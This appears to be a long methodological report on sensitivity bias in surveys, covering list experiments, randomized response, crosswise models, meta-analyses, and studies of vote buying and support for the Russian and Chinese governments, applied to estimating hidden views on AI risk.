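# How large sensitivity bias in surveys usually is, and what that implies for hidden views on AI risk

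## What is sensitivity bias and how do surveys detect it?

Sensitivity bias is the survey error that arises when people misreport because they fear being judged or punished for a true answer. For example, people may deny having sold their vote, or claim to have voted when they stayed home. Survey researchers have worried about this since at least the 1950s, mostly under the name social desirability bias, though that term strictly covers only misreporting to look good to others. They have also developed ways of asking that hide each person's answer but still let them estimate how common something is in a group. The difference between those estimates and the results of ordinary questions gives an idea of how much people conceal.

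The size of that gap matters when reading surveys about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). An employee of an AI company might be more worried than they say (hidden alarm), and a member of a group that takes the danger seriously might be less convinced than they say (hidden dissent). An ordinary questionnaire cannot reveal either. But researchers have compared direct and hidden answers on other subjects for decades, from drug use to support for dictators, and their results give some idea of how large the gap might be for AI risk.

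### Reported share minus true share

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, define the bias by starting from a single respondent. A statement is either true of this person or not, and the person, when asked directly, either agrees with it or not. Averaging over the group turns these into a true share and a reported share, and the bias is the difference between them:

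sensitivity bias = share who report it when asked directly − share for whom it is true

A difference between the reported and true rates counts as sensitivity bias only if the sensitivity of the question causes it. The bias is positive when people overreport and negative when they underreport. If 30% of a population has used some drug, 22% say so, and fear explains the difference, the bias is −8 percentage points.

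Sensitivity bias measures how far a survey's estimate for the whole group is from the truth, so it can be small even when a large fraction of the people with the trait lie about it. When people underreport a trait, the bias equals the share who have it multiplied by the fraction of them who deny it. If 4% of people have used heroin and half of them deny it, the survey is off by only 2 percentage points. If 60% have driven drunk and half of them deny it, the survey is off by 30 points.

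The reported and true shares can differ for many reasons besides fear. In the 1952 US National Election Study, 74% of respondents reported voting, while official turnout was 63%. Embarrassment may explain only part of that gap. Some people misremember, perhaps because they voted in an earlier election, and some misunderstand the question. People who agree to a long interview about politics may also vote more than people who refuse one, in which case many of the surplus voters were telling the truth. Survey researchers use the term nonresponse bias for such differences between people who answer a survey and people who don't.

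Hiding people's answers does nothing for any of this. Someone who has honestly forgotten will give the same wrong answer however private the question is, and someone who never took part is missing from both the direct and the indirect version. (The line does blur in one place. If a topic is so intrusive that people skip the question, their discomfort produces a missing answer instead of a false one, and Blair and colleagues count that as a form of sensitivity too.)

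The definition also applies only if respondents have a true answer to hide. That is a fairly safe assumption for a question like "did you take money?" It is less safe for opinions, since some people have no definite view and come up with one only because an interviewer asks. Someone asked about AI catastrophe for the first time could easily be in that position.

### Four conditions for misreporting

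According to Blair and colleagues, sensitivity bias arises in a respondent if, and only if, four things hold at once:

1. The respondent has someone in mind while answering. This is the *social referent*: an interviewer, a spouse in the next room, an employer, the government, or even the respondent's own self.
2. The respondent believes that this referent can learn the answer, at least roughly.
3. The respondent believes that the referent prefers a particular answer, or prefers silence.
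4. The respondent expects that a different answer would cost them or others something, such as embarrassment, a fine, prison or violence.

The conditions concern what the respondent believes, which may have little to do with how the survey works. Blair, Coppock and Moor give an example in the supplementary materials for the same article. In the Afrobarometer, a series of face-to-face surveys in African countries, interviewers end by asking respondents who they think sent the interviewer. The answers vary a great deal within and between countries, and some respondents name the government. Those respondents have a different referent in mind from a neighbor who thinks the interviewer came from a university.

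Suppose a respondent is asked whether they exchanged their vote for money, gifts or services. The interviewer hears the answer and presumably prefers a no, and a yes might make the respondent look like a bad citizen or poor enough to need the money. All four conditions therefore hold for this referent. State authorities would also prefer a no, and in most countries they could prosecute. But they learn the answer only if the survey's promise of anonymity is broken, so a respondent who trusts the promise has no reason to lie because of them. The politician who paid would rather the respondent kept quiet, and could leave them out next time.

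If one condition is absent, we should not expect sensitivity bias. The political scientist Cesi Cruz, whom Blair and colleagues cite, found little sign of bias in answers to direct questions about vote buying in the Philippines. Cruz guessed that the practice is very common there, or that the authorities rarely enforce the law against it. In either case, respondents would risk little by truthfully answering yes.

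This reasoning gives only educated guesses about sensitivity bias, so its size has to be measured. With some imagination, one can find a referent and a penalty for almost any question, including many that people turn out to answer honestly.

### The list experiment

Political scientists mostly measure sensitivity bias with the list experiment, also called the item count technique, which Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in a 1984 dissertation. Respondents hear a list of statements and say only how many apply to them. Researchers include the sensitive statement in the list for a randomly chosen group of respondents.

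The political scientist Eric Kramon used this method to study vote buying in Kenya's 2007 election. *Survey List Experiment Details* (Kramon 2017) describes a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 people. Trained interviewers visited them at home and questioned them in Kiswahili. A direct question about bribes, asked face to face by a stranger, easily meets the first two conditions.

Kramon randomly split the sample into three groups. Interviewers read the control group a list of four things that might have happened during the campaign: politicians put up posters where the respondent lived, the respondent read the newspaper almost every day to follow the campaign, the respondent met a politician in person to discuss the candidacy, and the respondent talked about the campaign with a chief or other traditional leader. The interviewers asked how many of the four had happened and told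 people not to say which. The second group heard the same four items plus a fifth, that they had received money from a party or politician. For the third group, the fifth item was that they had voted for a party or politician because of such money. Someone in either of these groups who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether the fifth item is one of the two.

Blair and colleagues tabulate how many people gave each answer. The last two columns follow from their counts by simple arithmetic.

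| List | Answered "one" | "Two" | "Three" | "Four" | "Five" | People | Mean count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four items only | 290 | 235 | 72 | 25 | (not possible) | 622 | 1.730 |
| With "received money" | 235 | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 | 653 | 1.934 |
| With "voted because of it" | 215 | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 | 569 | 1.965 |

In the control group, 290 people reported one item, 235 reported two, 72 reported three and 25 reported four. That makes 1,076 items among 622 people, an average of 1.730. The average was 1.934 in the "received money" group (1,263 items among 653 people) and 1.965 in the "voted because of it" group (1,118 items among 569 people).

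Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the four shared items should add about the same amount to each group's average, so any surplus has to come from the fifth item. That item adds one to the count of each person for whom it is true and nothing to anyone else's, so the surplus equals the share of people for whom it is true. For receiving money, the surplus is 1.934 − 1.730 = 0.204, or 20.4%. For voting because of it, the surplus is 1.965 − 1.730 = 0.235, or 23.5%.

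The survey also asked about both things directly. Blair and colleagues report that 23.0% said they had received money, 2.6 points more than the list estimate, which chance could easily explain. Only 7.6% said that money had decided their vote, 15.9 points less than the list estimate. With the usual allowance for chance, the underreporting on that question is between about 6 and 26 points. If the list estimate is right, around two in three of the people whose vote was swayed by the money denied it.

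The four conditions make this contrast plausible. People may feel little shame about taking a handout that a campaign is distributing, but telling an interviewer that it decided their vote is more embarrassing.

The figures also show how rough the method is. Each list estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, meaning that it would typically miss by about that much through chance alone. Chance could therefore easily explain why the estimated share of Kenyans who voted because of money (23.5%) is 3 points higher than the share who received any (20.4%), even though the first group should be no larger than the second. *Electoral Clientelism in Kenya* (2017), a chapter of Kramon's book on the subject, sensibly puts both at about 20%.

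The direct answers had standard errors of 1 point or less. List estimates are noisier because only some of the respondents see the sensitive item and because the number of harmless items that apply varies from person to person. Blair and colleagues calculate that, for a typical list and 2,000 respondents, the list estimate has about 14 times the variance of the direct one, so a researcher would need 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. Miller's earlier partial remedy, giving everyone two different lists with the sensitive item on one of them, roughly halves the variance. An unbiased but noisy estimate can easily be further from the truth than a precise but slightly biased one. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a standard list experiment with 1,000 respondents is the better choice only if the direct question is off by more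 than 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points.

### What the subtraction takes for granted

Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, set out two assumptions behind the arithmetic. One is that adding the sensitive item does not change how many of the other items people count. People can be untruthful about those other items, as long as they would count the same number of them on either list.

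A list experiment can mislead if adding the sensitive item changes how people judge the other items. In 1991 a US survey on race asked people how many of several things made them angry or upset. The short list had a higher gasoline tax, million-dollar salaries for athletes and pollution by large corporations. The long list added a black family moving in next door. Someone who compares the items with each other might find the gasoline tax more or less upsetting once the neighbors are on the list. The difference between the two lists' averages would then reflect that change as well as prejudice.

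The other assumption is that people count the sensitive item truthfully. They are most tempted not to when every item on the list applies to them, because the highest count reveals their answer to the sensitive one. In Kenya, twelve people who heard the "received money" list answered "five", which told the interviewer that they had received money. Others for whom all five items were true may have said "four". Both assumptions can fail in several known ways, including careless answering, and the resulting errors can make the estimate too high or too low.

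Even when a list estimate is perfect, the gap between it and the direct answer equals sensitivity bias only under further assumptions. The two questions must describe the sensitive matter in the same words, to people from the same population, and their order must make no difference. Similar fractions of people must also decline to answer each question, which doesn't always happen. In a 1994 survey that Blair and Imai discuss, 6.5% gave no answer to a direct question about affirmative action, while everyone answered the list version. Where these assumptions fail, the gap still measures how much the two ways of asking differ, but part of it may not be sensitivity bias.

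A list experiment can reassure people who worry about the interviewer, a listening relative or whoever handles the data later. But people who won't admit something to themselves will still leave it out of the count.

### Randomized response and the crosswise model

Randomized response uses a chance device, something like a coin flip, whose result the interviewer cannot see. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) traces the method to a 1965 proposal by Warner. In Warner's design, which *A Shiny Application for Conducting Electronic Surveys Using Randomized Response Techniques* (2021) describes, the device picks one of two opposite statements, "I have done this" or "I have not done this", and the respondent answers yes or no to it. The two statements must not be equally likely, or half the answers would be yes whatever the truth. *A Note on a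 Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (2019) credits a later version, which is easier to follow, to Richard Morton and Robert Boruch. Suppose 600 people each roll a die in private. Anyone who rolls a one must say no, anyone who rolls a six must say yes, and everyone else tells the truth. About 100 people will say yes only because they rolled a six. If 180 say yes in total, the other 80 must come from the roughly 400 who answered truthfully, so the estimated share is 80 out of 400, or 20%. The researcher still can't be certain about any individual, because any particular yes could have come from rolling a six.

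A nervous respondent can still say no whatever the die shows. The crosswise model prevents this because neither of its answers amounts to a denial. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson 2020) illustrates it with a survey on corruption in Costa Rica. Respondents read two statements, one that they would bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket and one that their mother was born in October, November or December. They say only whether the statements match (both true or both false) or differ. Researchers know roughly how many mothers were born in those months, so they can estimate the share of respondents who would pay a bribe. If a quarter of mothers were born then and 65% of respondents say the statements match, the estimate is 20%. The instructions are odd enough that some people answer more or less at random, which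 pushes the estimate toward 50%.

### What a meta-analysis adds

A single list experiment can easily be off by 5 percentage points or more, so it rarely settles whether people are hiding anything. A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. The usual kind, a random-effects meta-analysis, assumes that the true bias varies between studies, since selling a vote may be shameful in one country and routine in another. Results therefore differ both because of chance in who was sampled and because people misport by different amounts in different studies. Researchers know roughly how much variation chance alone should produce, and they use any variation beyond that to estimate how much the true biases differ.

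The analysis therefore gives both the average of the true biases and their spread around it. More precise studies get more weight in the average, but the weights become more even when the true biases vary widely, because even a very precise study is evidence about only one setting.

The average bias shows how much people underreport across a set of survey questions, but it can be a poor guide to any one question. Suppose half the questions in a large collection have no bias and the other half have 20 points of underreporting. With enough studies, researchers could estimate the average at 10 points, give or take one, even though no question in the collection has a bias anywhere near 10. To predict the bias in a new study, researchers need a prediction interval, the range within which that study's true bias should fall. More studies make the estimate of the average more precise, but they do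 not shrink the prediction interval to nothing, because the bias really does vary between questions.

*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports an average bias of 3.5 points across list experiments where researchers expected underreporting. Blair and colleagues give a 95% prediction interval that runs from 26 points of underreporting to 19 points of overreporting. Researchers applying these results to a question about AI risk have to start from that wide range, and can narrow it only by working out which of the tested questions theirs most resembles.

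## How large is the average gap between direct and indirect answers?

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment run by the end of 2017, whether or not it was published in a journal. They searched Google Scholar, SSRN (a site for working papers), Dataverse (an archive where researchers deposit their data) and seven years of political science conference programs. They also followed the citations from several early papers on the method. They found 487 experiments in 154 papers.

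Blair and colleagues could get both a list estimate and a direct answer for only 285 of the 487 experiments. They dropped another 21 because the topic wasn't sensitive, which left 264 experiments from 92 papers. Researchers expected underreporting in 196 of these, for example of selling a vote, and overreporting in the other 68, for example of turning out to vote. Blair and colleagues took these predictions from the original papers wherever they could.

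For the list estimates, Blair and colleagues used the original data if it was available. Otherwise they used published counts, like the Kenyan ones, or failing that, the estimate and standard error printed in the paper. For the few papers that printed no standard error, they estimated it with a regression model. The direct answers are the ones the original researchers reported. Public surveys could have supplied alternatives on some topics, but choosing among them would have raised the suspicion that the team was steering the result.

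### How the pooling works

The standard error of the gap between a direct answer and a list estimate is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Nearly all of it comes from the list. In Kenya, the standard errors were 5 points for the list and 1 point for the direct question, which gives a standard error of 5.1 points for the gap.

The random-effects model treats each observed gap as a sum:

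observed gap = average bias + this study's departure from the average + chance error

The chance error has the standard error just described. In the model, the departures follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ (tau). Blair and colleagues estimated the average and τ together, using Bayesian methods and without assuming beforehand how large either was likely to be.

An experiment with standard error s gets a weight of 1/(s² + τ²). The published intervals imply that τ is about 11 points where researchers expected underreporting, which is large compared with most standard errors. An experiment with a standard error of 2 points therefore gets only about 1.7 times the weight of one with a standard error of 10.

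The model also pulls each result toward the average, especially noisy ones. The Kenyan list experiment suggested that direct answers understated by 15.9 points the share of people whose votes were swayed by money. Accounting for the other experiments lowers the best estimate to about 14 points.

These are the overall results, in percentage points:

| Expected direction | Experiments | Average bias | 95% interval for the average | 50% prediction interval | 95% prediction interval |
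|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underreporting | 196 | 3.5 under | 2 to 5 under | 11 under to 4 over | 26 under to 19 over |
| Overreporting | 68 | 12 over | 8 to 15 over | 3 to 20 over | 13 under to 36 over |

The averages are fairly precise, but the biases vary widely from case to case. If they follow a bell curve, as assumed in the model, then where researchers expected underreporting, people underreport by more than 10 points in about 28% of cases and don't underreport at all in about 38%. Where researchers expected overreporting, people overreport by more than 10 points in slightly more than half of cases. Some of this variation probably comes from flawed lists, which can change the gap just as a real difference in honesty would.

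Blair and colleagues summarize their results by calling the biases "typically smaller than 10 percentage points". This is true by a small margin, since under the same bell curves, the true bias is below 10 points, in either direction, for about 55% of the questions. The phrase describes most biases, but some readers have taken it for an average. *A Scent of Strategy* (Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona, 2024), a report on a Spanish list experiment about immigrants, cites the article as showing that list experiments improve on direct questions by 10 points on average. Neither average in the table is 10, and combining the two gives a figure well below 10.

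Quoted figures also differ because the article contains errors. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects eleven statements in the results text and leaves the results table unchanged. One correction concerns the average underreporting, which is 3.5 points but appears as 3 in the text and is rounded to 4 in the table. Four other corrections are just as small. The remaining six matter more (one estimate had the wrong sign), but they all concern particular topics, and none changes a conclusion.

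### Two higher averages for the same method

Two other teams have pooled list experiments, and both found average gaps close to 9 points. Li and Van den Noortgate (2022), in *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique*, combined 246 comparisons from 54 studies. On average, the estimated chance that a respondent selects the sensitive item was 8.9 points higher in list experiments than with direct questions.

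Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, analyzed 303 comparisons from 124 samples in 89 articles. Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler (2019) reported an average gap of 8.5 points in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, the slides for a workshop talk covering the same number of articles, samples and comparisons. Rinken and colleagues cite the 2021 article for the same figure.

According to the slides, the team screened 862 papers and excluded 719 that either weren't about the method or had no survey data evaluating it. They excluded another 54 that lacked a direct question or essential numbers, repeated a study already in the set, asked only harmless questions or had severe flaws.

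The team counted a gap as positive when it went in the expected direction. They subtracted the direct answer from the list estimate for things people might hide, such as a crime, and did the reverse for things people might boast about, such as voting. The 95% prediction interval runs from 11 points in the unexpected direction to 28 points in the expected one. If gaps follow a bell curve with that spread, roughly one new study in five would find a gap in the unexpected direction. Junkermann and colleagues conclude that the technique works but isn't reliable.

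Li and Van den Noortgate found that the gap between direct and indirect answers depends on whether a culture is collectivist or individualist, whether the topic is socially desirable, and how many harmless items the list contains. Junkermann and colleagues found larger gaps in Africa, Asia and the Arab world than in Western countries, and slightly larger gaps for socially desirable answers. Miller's two-list version, which reduces noise, gave smaller gaps than the ordinary design.

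The regional difference is hard to interpret because researchers ask about different topics in different regions. Most studies of vote buying, for example, come from outside the rich democracies. Blair and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to compare face-to-face, telephone and online surveys, because the survey method was too closely tied to the topic.

The gap may not grow with the sensitivity of the question. Ehler and colleagues had eight experts rate each item from 1 (not sensitive at all) to 7 (very sensitive). According to Rinken and colleagues, the published article reported that the list experiment added less on more sensitive items. The experts may have misjudged what embarrasses people. Or people with the most to hide may not trust the list either, in which case a small gap on a very sensitive question is poor evidence that they answered honestly.

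### Why the averages differ

Part of the disagreement is only a matter of presentation. Blair and colleagues report the two directions separately, while the other two teams give a single figure for both. If we count every gap in the expected direction as positive and weight the two averages in the table by the number of experiments, we get:

(196 × 3.5 + 68 × 12) / 264 = 5.7 points

Weighting them by precision instead gives a little over 5 points. The proper comparison is therefore about 6 points against about 9, which is a much smaller conflict than 3.5 against 8.5.

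The mix of questions could explain part of the remaining 3 points, but probably not all of them. Overreporting items show larger gaps, and they make up 26% of the experiments that Blair and colleagues analyzed. Based on their two averages, that share would have to be nearly 60% to produce an overall figure of 8.5.

The weighting method doesn't seem important either. Junkermann and colleagues got an average of 8.5 or 8.6 with each of the four methods they tried: a plain mean, a standard random-effects model, and two models that allow for several estimates coming from the same sample.

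The choice of studies is probably the main reason for the difference. Blair and colleagues put a lot of effort into finding unpublished work, mostly in political science, by searching conference programs and data archives. Ehler and colleagues also looked for unpublished studies, but they relied more on databases of published research from all fields and dropped studies with severe flaws. If flawed or unpublished experiments tend to show smaller gaps, including more of them would lower the average.

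Average overreporting in the table is more than three times as large as average underreporting. This is puzzling because whether an error on a yes-or-no question counts as overreporting or underreporting depends on the wording. If 12% of people falsely claim to support a government, the survey overreports support by 12 points and underreports lack of support by the same amount. The difference between the averages must therefore come from the subjects or the method.

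The overreporting average falls only to about 11 points without the experiments on support for authoritarian regimes, even though these make up 21 of the 68 overreporting experiments and show an unusually large bias.

A flaw in the lists could produce the same pattern. If people tend to undercount when the list is longer, whatever the extra item is, list estimates would be too low on every subject. This would hide some of the underreporting and exaggerate the overreporting. An undercount of about 4 points would turn a true bias of 8 points in both directions into the 3.5 and 12 that Blair and colleagues found. There is no direct evidence that this happened across the 264 experiments, but the possibility is a reason not to read much into the difference between the two rows.

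For AI risk, a pooled figure of 6 to 9 points is therefore a sensible starting point for both hidden alarm and hidden dissent. Hidden alarm sounds like underreporting and hidden dissent like overreporting, but that alone doesn't justify starting from 3.5 points for alarm and 12 for dissent.

### Randomized response and the crosswise model

The other indirect methods have fewer studies behind them. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues concluded that randomized response gives more valid answers than direct questions. This advantage grew with the sensitivity of the topic, as one would hope, which is the opposite of the later finding for lists. Junkermann and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis covered only 38 studies.

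For the crosswise model, Schnell and Thomas (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, pooled 141 items from 33 publications. The average difference between the crosswise and direct estimates was 4.88, with a 95% interval from 4.56 to 5.21. These must be percentage points, because a difference between two proportions can't exceed 1. (The gaps were larger in highly educated samples, such as students.)

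That interval is suspiciously narrow. A random-effects analysis of 141 items could estimate the average that precisely only if the true gaps had a standard deviation of 2 points or less, and for list experiments the standard deviation is around 10. It seems more likely that the calculation made little allowance for real differences between items, so the average of 4.88 may be much less certain than the interval suggests.

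A second meta-analysis, *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (2021), covers 89 items from 34 comparisons. The crosswise estimate was lower than the direct one for only five items. The average gap was 0.49 on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so this figure can't be compared directly with the other averages. With a gap of that size, a direct estimate of 2% would correspond to a crosswise estimate of 6%, and a direct estimate of 10% to a crosswise estimate of 21%.

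The gap between the two methods disappeared when the direct answer was near 50%. The meta-analysis treats this as a sign that the crosswise model helps more with more sensitive topics. It measures sensitivity by how far the direct answer lies from 50%, on the reasoning that people see having a rare trait, or lacking a common one, as a departure from the norm. But many things are rare without being embarrassing, such as having a tropical disease in Germany, which this measure would count as highly sensitive.

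Random answering would produce the same pattern, because it pulls crosswise estimates toward 50%. Suppose 5% of people have done something and all of them would admit it if asked directly. If a tenth of respondents choose their crosswise answer at random, the crosswise estimate is 9.5%. Random answering alone would then create a gap of 4.5 points, nearly as large as the average that Schnell and Thomas found.

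In *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann (2021) tested for false positives by asking German students and a Swiss online panel about things that almost none of them would have experienced, such as Chagas disease or receiving a donated organ. Some crosswise estimates reached 15%, while the list experiments averaged close to zero. All of the meta-analyses rely to some extent on the assumption that a higher estimate of something embarrassing is more accurate, which is especially risky for the crosswise model. Its average gap is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much people conceal than as an estimate of it.

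### Unpublished results and the choice of topics

All of these averages would be too high if researchers leave experiments that find nothing unpublished. Blair and colleagues heard from many scholars who had decided not to publish a list experiment for this reason. They tracked down the unpublished experiments they could but are sure they missed some.

Suppose there are another 100 unpublished experiments, and their average gap is zero. Adding them would lower the pooled average from 5.7 points to 4.1, a sizable correction, but one that would hardly change one's view of how honest people are in surveys.

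A small, noisy experiment reaches statistical significance only if its gap is large. If researchers discard insignificant results, the small experiments that survive should therefore show larger gaps than the big ones. Junkermann and colleagues tested for this pattern in three ways. A regression test showed no clear sign of it (p = 0.44). A procedure for estimating the number of missing studies gave zero. A rank correlation test showed a weak relationship, but its sign was negative, which under the usual calculation would mean that noisier studies had smaller gaps. They concluded that publication bias had not inflated their average.

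This is somewhat reassuring, though such tests would not detect selective reporting if researchers dropped null results from large and small experiments alike. Blair and colleagues chose not to run them, arguing that one can't tell which results researchers would want to suppress. Some list experiments aim to estimate how common something is, and these can be published even if the gap is zero. In others, the theory predicts a gap of zero, as in Coppock's 2017 study of whether "shy" Trump supporters had misled the pollsters.

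Researchers may also be reluctant to share estimates from lists that failed. Of the 166 experiments with enough information to check, 160 passed a statistical test for whether adding the sensitive item changed people's answers to the other items. Blair and colleagues suspect that this reluctance inflates the pass rate. It's unclear whether including the unreported lists would raise or lower the average gap.

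The choice of topics probably affects the averages more than any of this. Researchers accept the extra cost and noise of a list experiment because they, or the reviewers they have in mind, expect people to misreport. Blair and colleagues also kept only the topics on which someone had predicted misreporting. The average of 6 to 9 points therefore applies to questions where bias was already expected, and the bias is presumably smaller for survey questions in general.

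(Selection could also work in the opposite direction. Where a true answer is most dangerous, researchers may be unable to run a survey at all, or may decide that it would be wrong to try.)

These teams pooled questions on which researchers already suspected misreporting. Anyone who wonders whether AI researchers are hiding their alarm has the same suspicion about survey questions on AI risk, so the suspicion is no reason to estimate a gap smaller or larger than the averages.

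## Which subjects show large gaps and which show almost none?

Blair and colleagues also pooled their list experiments by subject. The table gives the results in percentage points, using the figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* where the article's text is wrong.

| Subject | Expected direction | Experiments | Average bias | 95% interval for the average | 50% prediction interval | 95% prediction interval |
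|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Over | 21 | 14.2 over | 7 to 21 over | 5 to 24 over | 14 under to 42 over |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Under | 13 | 8 under | 16 under to 0 | 16 under to 0 | 31 under to 16 over |
| Vote buying | Under | 19 | 8.4 under | 13 to 4 under | 14 to 3 under | 25 under to 8 over |
| Turnout | Over | 10 | 7 over | 1 under to 14 over | 0 to 13 over | 12 under to 26 over |
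| Racial prejudice | Under | 9 | 4 over | 2 under to 10 over | 1 to 7 over | 5 under to 13 over |
| Religious prejudice | Under | 12 | 1 under | 7 under to 4 over | 5 under to 2 over | 12 under to 9 over |
| Anti-gay prejudice | Under | 16 | 1 under | 8 under to 6 over | 8 under to 6 over | 22 under to 20 over |
| Acceptance of gay people | Over | 5 | 2 under | 19 under to 14 over | 12 under to 8 over | 31 under to 27 over |

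The average bias is clearly different from zero only for vote buying and support for authoritarian regimes. The prediction intervals are wide, so even these subjects include settings with no bias. If the true biases follow a bell curve, then in about one setting in six people don't overreport their support for an authoritarian regime.

The table covers 105 of the 264 experiments. The rest deal with a mixture of other subjects, which Blair and colleagues don't report separately. Some of those subjects must have large gaps too. Sixty-eight overreporting experiments averaged 12 points, and the three overreporting rows in the table account for 36 of them, with an average of about 10. The other 32 must therefore average roughly 14 points, about the same as support for authoritarian regimes. (This is rough, because it gives every experiment equal weight.)

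### Support for authoritarian regimes

All four conditions for misreporting plausibly hold when someone in a dictatorship is asked about the dictator. The respondent is likely to have the state in mind, and informants might find out the answer. Propaganda makes the state's preferred answer obvious, and giving a different one could lead to harassment, prison or worse.

The 14.2-point average covers only two countries. According to the supplementary materials by Blair and colleagues, 14 of the 21 experiments were in Russia and seven were in China. One researcher, Kirill Kalinin, ran ten of the Russian experiments. A few items have little to do with supporting the regime, such as a Chinese one that begins "My house should belong to me forever".

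The gaps also differ by more than fear could explain. In March 2015 the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, ran list experiments on Vladimir Putin for two research teams. Kalinin's item on approval of the president's work gave a gap of 43 points, the largest of the 21. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real*, report gaps of 8 and 9 points from their own lists. Fear could hardly have differed so much between two surveys run by the same pollster in the same month, and chance is unlikely to produce a difference of 34 points. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two teams built their lists and worded their items.

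### Putin and the war in Ukraine

Frye and colleagues have run the longest series of list experiments on one leader. In each survey, Levada interviewers asked a nationally representative sample of Russians how many politicians on a list they supported. One version listed three party leaders of the day, and another listed Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin. For a random part of the sample, the list also included Putin.

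| Survey | Direct question | List estimates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 86% | 81%, 79% | 5, 7 |
| March 2015 | 88% | 80%, 79% | 8, 9 |
| November 2020 | 63% | 54%, 50% | 9, 13 |
| February 2021 | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40%, 44% | 23, 19 |
| June 2021 | 69% | 46%, 48% | 23, 21 |
| June 2022 | 84% | 63%, 55% | 21, 29 |

The gap was much larger in 2021 and 2022 than in 2015. Frye and colleagues doubt that growing fear is the main reason, even though the state had become more openly repressive, poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 and arresting him when he returned in January 2021. Their reason is that their lists also understated support for figures such as Fidel Castro, whom Russians have no reason to lie about. They think Putin is probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggest, though they can't rule out some overreporting.

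The two methods agree much better about changes in Putin's popularity than about its level. Between June 2021 and June 2022, a period in which Russia invaded Ukraine, his support rose by 15 points on both the direct question (from 69% to 84%) and the list of historical leaders (from 48% to 63%). The direct answers from 2020 and early 2021 are also informative, because more than a third of respondents did not tell the interviewer that they supported him.

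Support for Navalny should have been one of the riskiest opinions to admit. In February 2021, just after the state jailed him, 20% of respondents openly said that they supported him, while two list experiments estimated his support at 21% and 15%. In March, the figures were 22% when asked directly and 23% from a list experiment. If the list experiments undercount support, his true support was higher, so these results don't prove that everyone answered honestly.

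Questions about the war are at least as risky, since Russia made it a crime in March 2022 to discredit its armed forces. *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) surveyed 3,000 people a month later through Toloka, a Russian website that pays people for small online tasks. The list contained monthly payments to poor families, legalizing same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion. Half of the respondents also saw "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". When asked directly, 68% supported those actions, compared with 53% in the list experiment.

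The gap came mostly from respondents who described themselves as unwilling to take risks. Their support was 66% on the direct question and 46% on the list. Among those more willing to take risks, the two methods produced similar results. We would expect this pattern if people feared a penalty.

The sample was younger, more urban and better educated than Russia as a whole. When Chapkovski and Schaub weighted it by age, sex and education, the figures became 71% and 61%. Their published article, *Solid support or secret dissent* (2022), uses a different online sample of 3,000 and also reports 71% and 61%. They still have little confidence that weighting fixes the problem, because people who do paid tasks online may differ from other Russians in ways that age and education don't capture.

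Chapkovski and Schaub collected more data after their first survey. In these data, 87% of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war, but the list experiment put their support at about the same level as everyone else's. Chapkovski and Schaub take this to mean that some people were trying to give the socially appropriate answer, which heavy viewers of state television would know best. Fear is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

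A list only partly protects opponents of the war. Someone who supports none of the items has to answer "zero", which reveals that they don't support the war. A careful respondent might add one to the count, in which case the list would overstate support too. Chapkovski and Schaub accept that their estimate may still be too high for this reason.

Another way to reduce the pressure is to let people decline to take a side. The analysis project Re: Russia (2025) reports surveys that offered "difficult to answer" and "do not want to answer" as explicit choices. About 62% declared support for the war in spring 2022, falling to 55% in 2023 and about 50% by October 2025. The 2022 figure is close to the list estimate of 61%. The surveys reached different people, so the match may be partly luck, but fewer people would plausibly claim to support a war if they could avoid the question without standing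 out.

### The Chinese government

Estimates of the gap in China range from a few points to more than 30. Wenfang Tang put a list experiment in the 2012–13 World Values Survey, which interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face. Trust in the central government was 92% when people were asked directly and 88% in the list experiment. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in a web survey and found a gap of about 25 points on the central government.

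Researchers surveyed another 1,602 Chinese internet users in spring 2018, just after China abolished its presidential term limit. The gap was 5 points for trust in local government (72% against 67%), 14 points for trust in the central government (90% against 77%), and 23 points for abolishing the term limit (60% against 37%, among people who took a side). This order makes sense because criticizing a county official is safer than criticizing the country's leader.

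The comparison between local and central government is especially useful because both lists had the same four harmless items. If people undercount on longer lists, that should have lowered both estimates by about the same amount, so it would not explain why the gap was 8 points larger for the central government. With only about 530 people per group, though, chance could produce a difference of that size.

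The largest gaps come from two online surveys in China in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 respondents each. Around 95% said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, compared with 65% to 70% in the list experiments. Above 85% said directly that China's system of government is best, compared with just over 50% in the list experiments. When asked directly, 8% of those unwilling to protest said that fear kept them from doing so, while the list experiments produced an estimate of 40% of all respondents. Because these two percentages have different bases, only part of the difference reflects concealment.

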